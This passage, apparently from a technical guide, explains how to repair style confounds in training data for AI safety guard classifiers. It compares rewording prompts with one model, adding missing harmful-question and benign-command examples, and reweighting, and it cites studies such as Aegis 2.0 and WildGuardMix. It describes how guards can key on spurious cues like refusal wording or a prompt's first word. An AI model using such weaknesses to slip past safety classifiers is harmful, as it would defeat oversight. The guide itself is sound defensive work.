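A developer can also keep all the requests and have one language model reword them, using the same instruction for both classes. This should remove many of the differences in style between the original authors. The model may still leave commands as commands, or soften only the harmful prompts, so the instruction should specify a target style that doesn't depend on the label.

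The guard would then learn from one model's prose but have to classify prompts written by everyone else. Keeping the original prompts in the training data would restore some human variety, but also part of the confound. If the developer combined the 2,000 invented prompts with 2,000 reworded ones, split evenly between commands and questions in each class, the first-word rule would still be 70% accurate.

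Zhou and colleagues used rewording only to correct labels. Annotators had often marked harmless tweets in African American English as toxic. The researchers had GPT-3 translate such tweets into a majority dialect and changed a toxic label if a classifier considered the translation harmless. This relabelled 954 tweets and reduced the false alarm rate on the dialect from 16.8% to 12.7%, a larger improvement than any filtering or training method they tried. But they advise against using the method in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen little of the dialect and could add toxic language. A model that rewords prompts for a guard could distort unfamiliar slang in the same way.

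### Adding the missing prompts

Adding prompts keeps the existing data and can fill a combination that is rare or absent. The invented dataset would need 800 more harmful questions and 800 more benign commands. *SAGE* (2026) describes this kind of repair for image data and notes that repeating scarce examples reduces variety and encourages overfitting. Generating new images for the underrepresented groups improved worst-group accuracy by up to 7.7 points over the best competing methods that also worked without group labels.

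The added questions can introduce a new confound. After this repair, 800 of the 900 harmful questions would come from the new batch and all 900 benign questions from the old one. A classifier could learn to label any question in the new generator's style as harmful. Using existing prompts from both classes as anchors for the new ones would reduce the style difference, and the style-only classifiers can show whether any remains.

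Aegis 2.0, a training dataset for guards, is an example of targeted additions. Its developers added 5,200 synthetic safe responses that went beyond plain refusals, such as by explaining a danger or offering other help. This gave guards more ways to recognise a safe response than its refusal wording. Feng and colleagues found that two guards trained on data from Aegis 2.0 relied less on refusal wording than three guards trained on WildGuardMix or a similar dataset. But the guards also differed in their underlying models and the rest of their training, so the comparison doesn't show that the added responses caused the difference. Retraining one guard with and without the 5,200 responses would test this.

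A repair may need only a small number of examples. In Xiao and colleagues' chatbot experiment, 50 safety examples in the matching style prevented most of the damage.

### When to reweight, add or regenerate

The developer should first have people check a sample of the labels, especially in the rare combinations of style and label, because rebalancing doesn't correct wrong labels. The developer should then count the prompts in each combination.

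| What the counts show | Repair | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination has hundreds of varied prompts | Cut the larger groups, or reweight if cutting leaves too little data | A dataset with 9,000 harmful commands and 1,000 harmful questions, and the reverse for benign prompts |
| A few combinations are rare or missing | Add prompts for them | The missing combination of refusal wording and a harmful label in WildGuardMix |
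| Each source or generator supplied only one class, or many traits predict the label | Regenerate at least one class, or reword both with one model | Ilin and colleagues' queries, with a different kind of model for each class |

"Hundreds" is a rule of thumb, and a large model may need more. Sometimes a developer can regenerate only part of the dataset. With Ilin and colleagues' data, for example, they could keep the unsafe queries and replace only the safe ones, using the same uncensored models.

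After the repair, the developer should rerun the style-only classifiers, using the new weights if the repair was reweighting, and test the retrained guard on prompts from an independent source. If style still predicts the label, or the guard still changes its decisions when only the style changes, the developer should move to the next row of the table.
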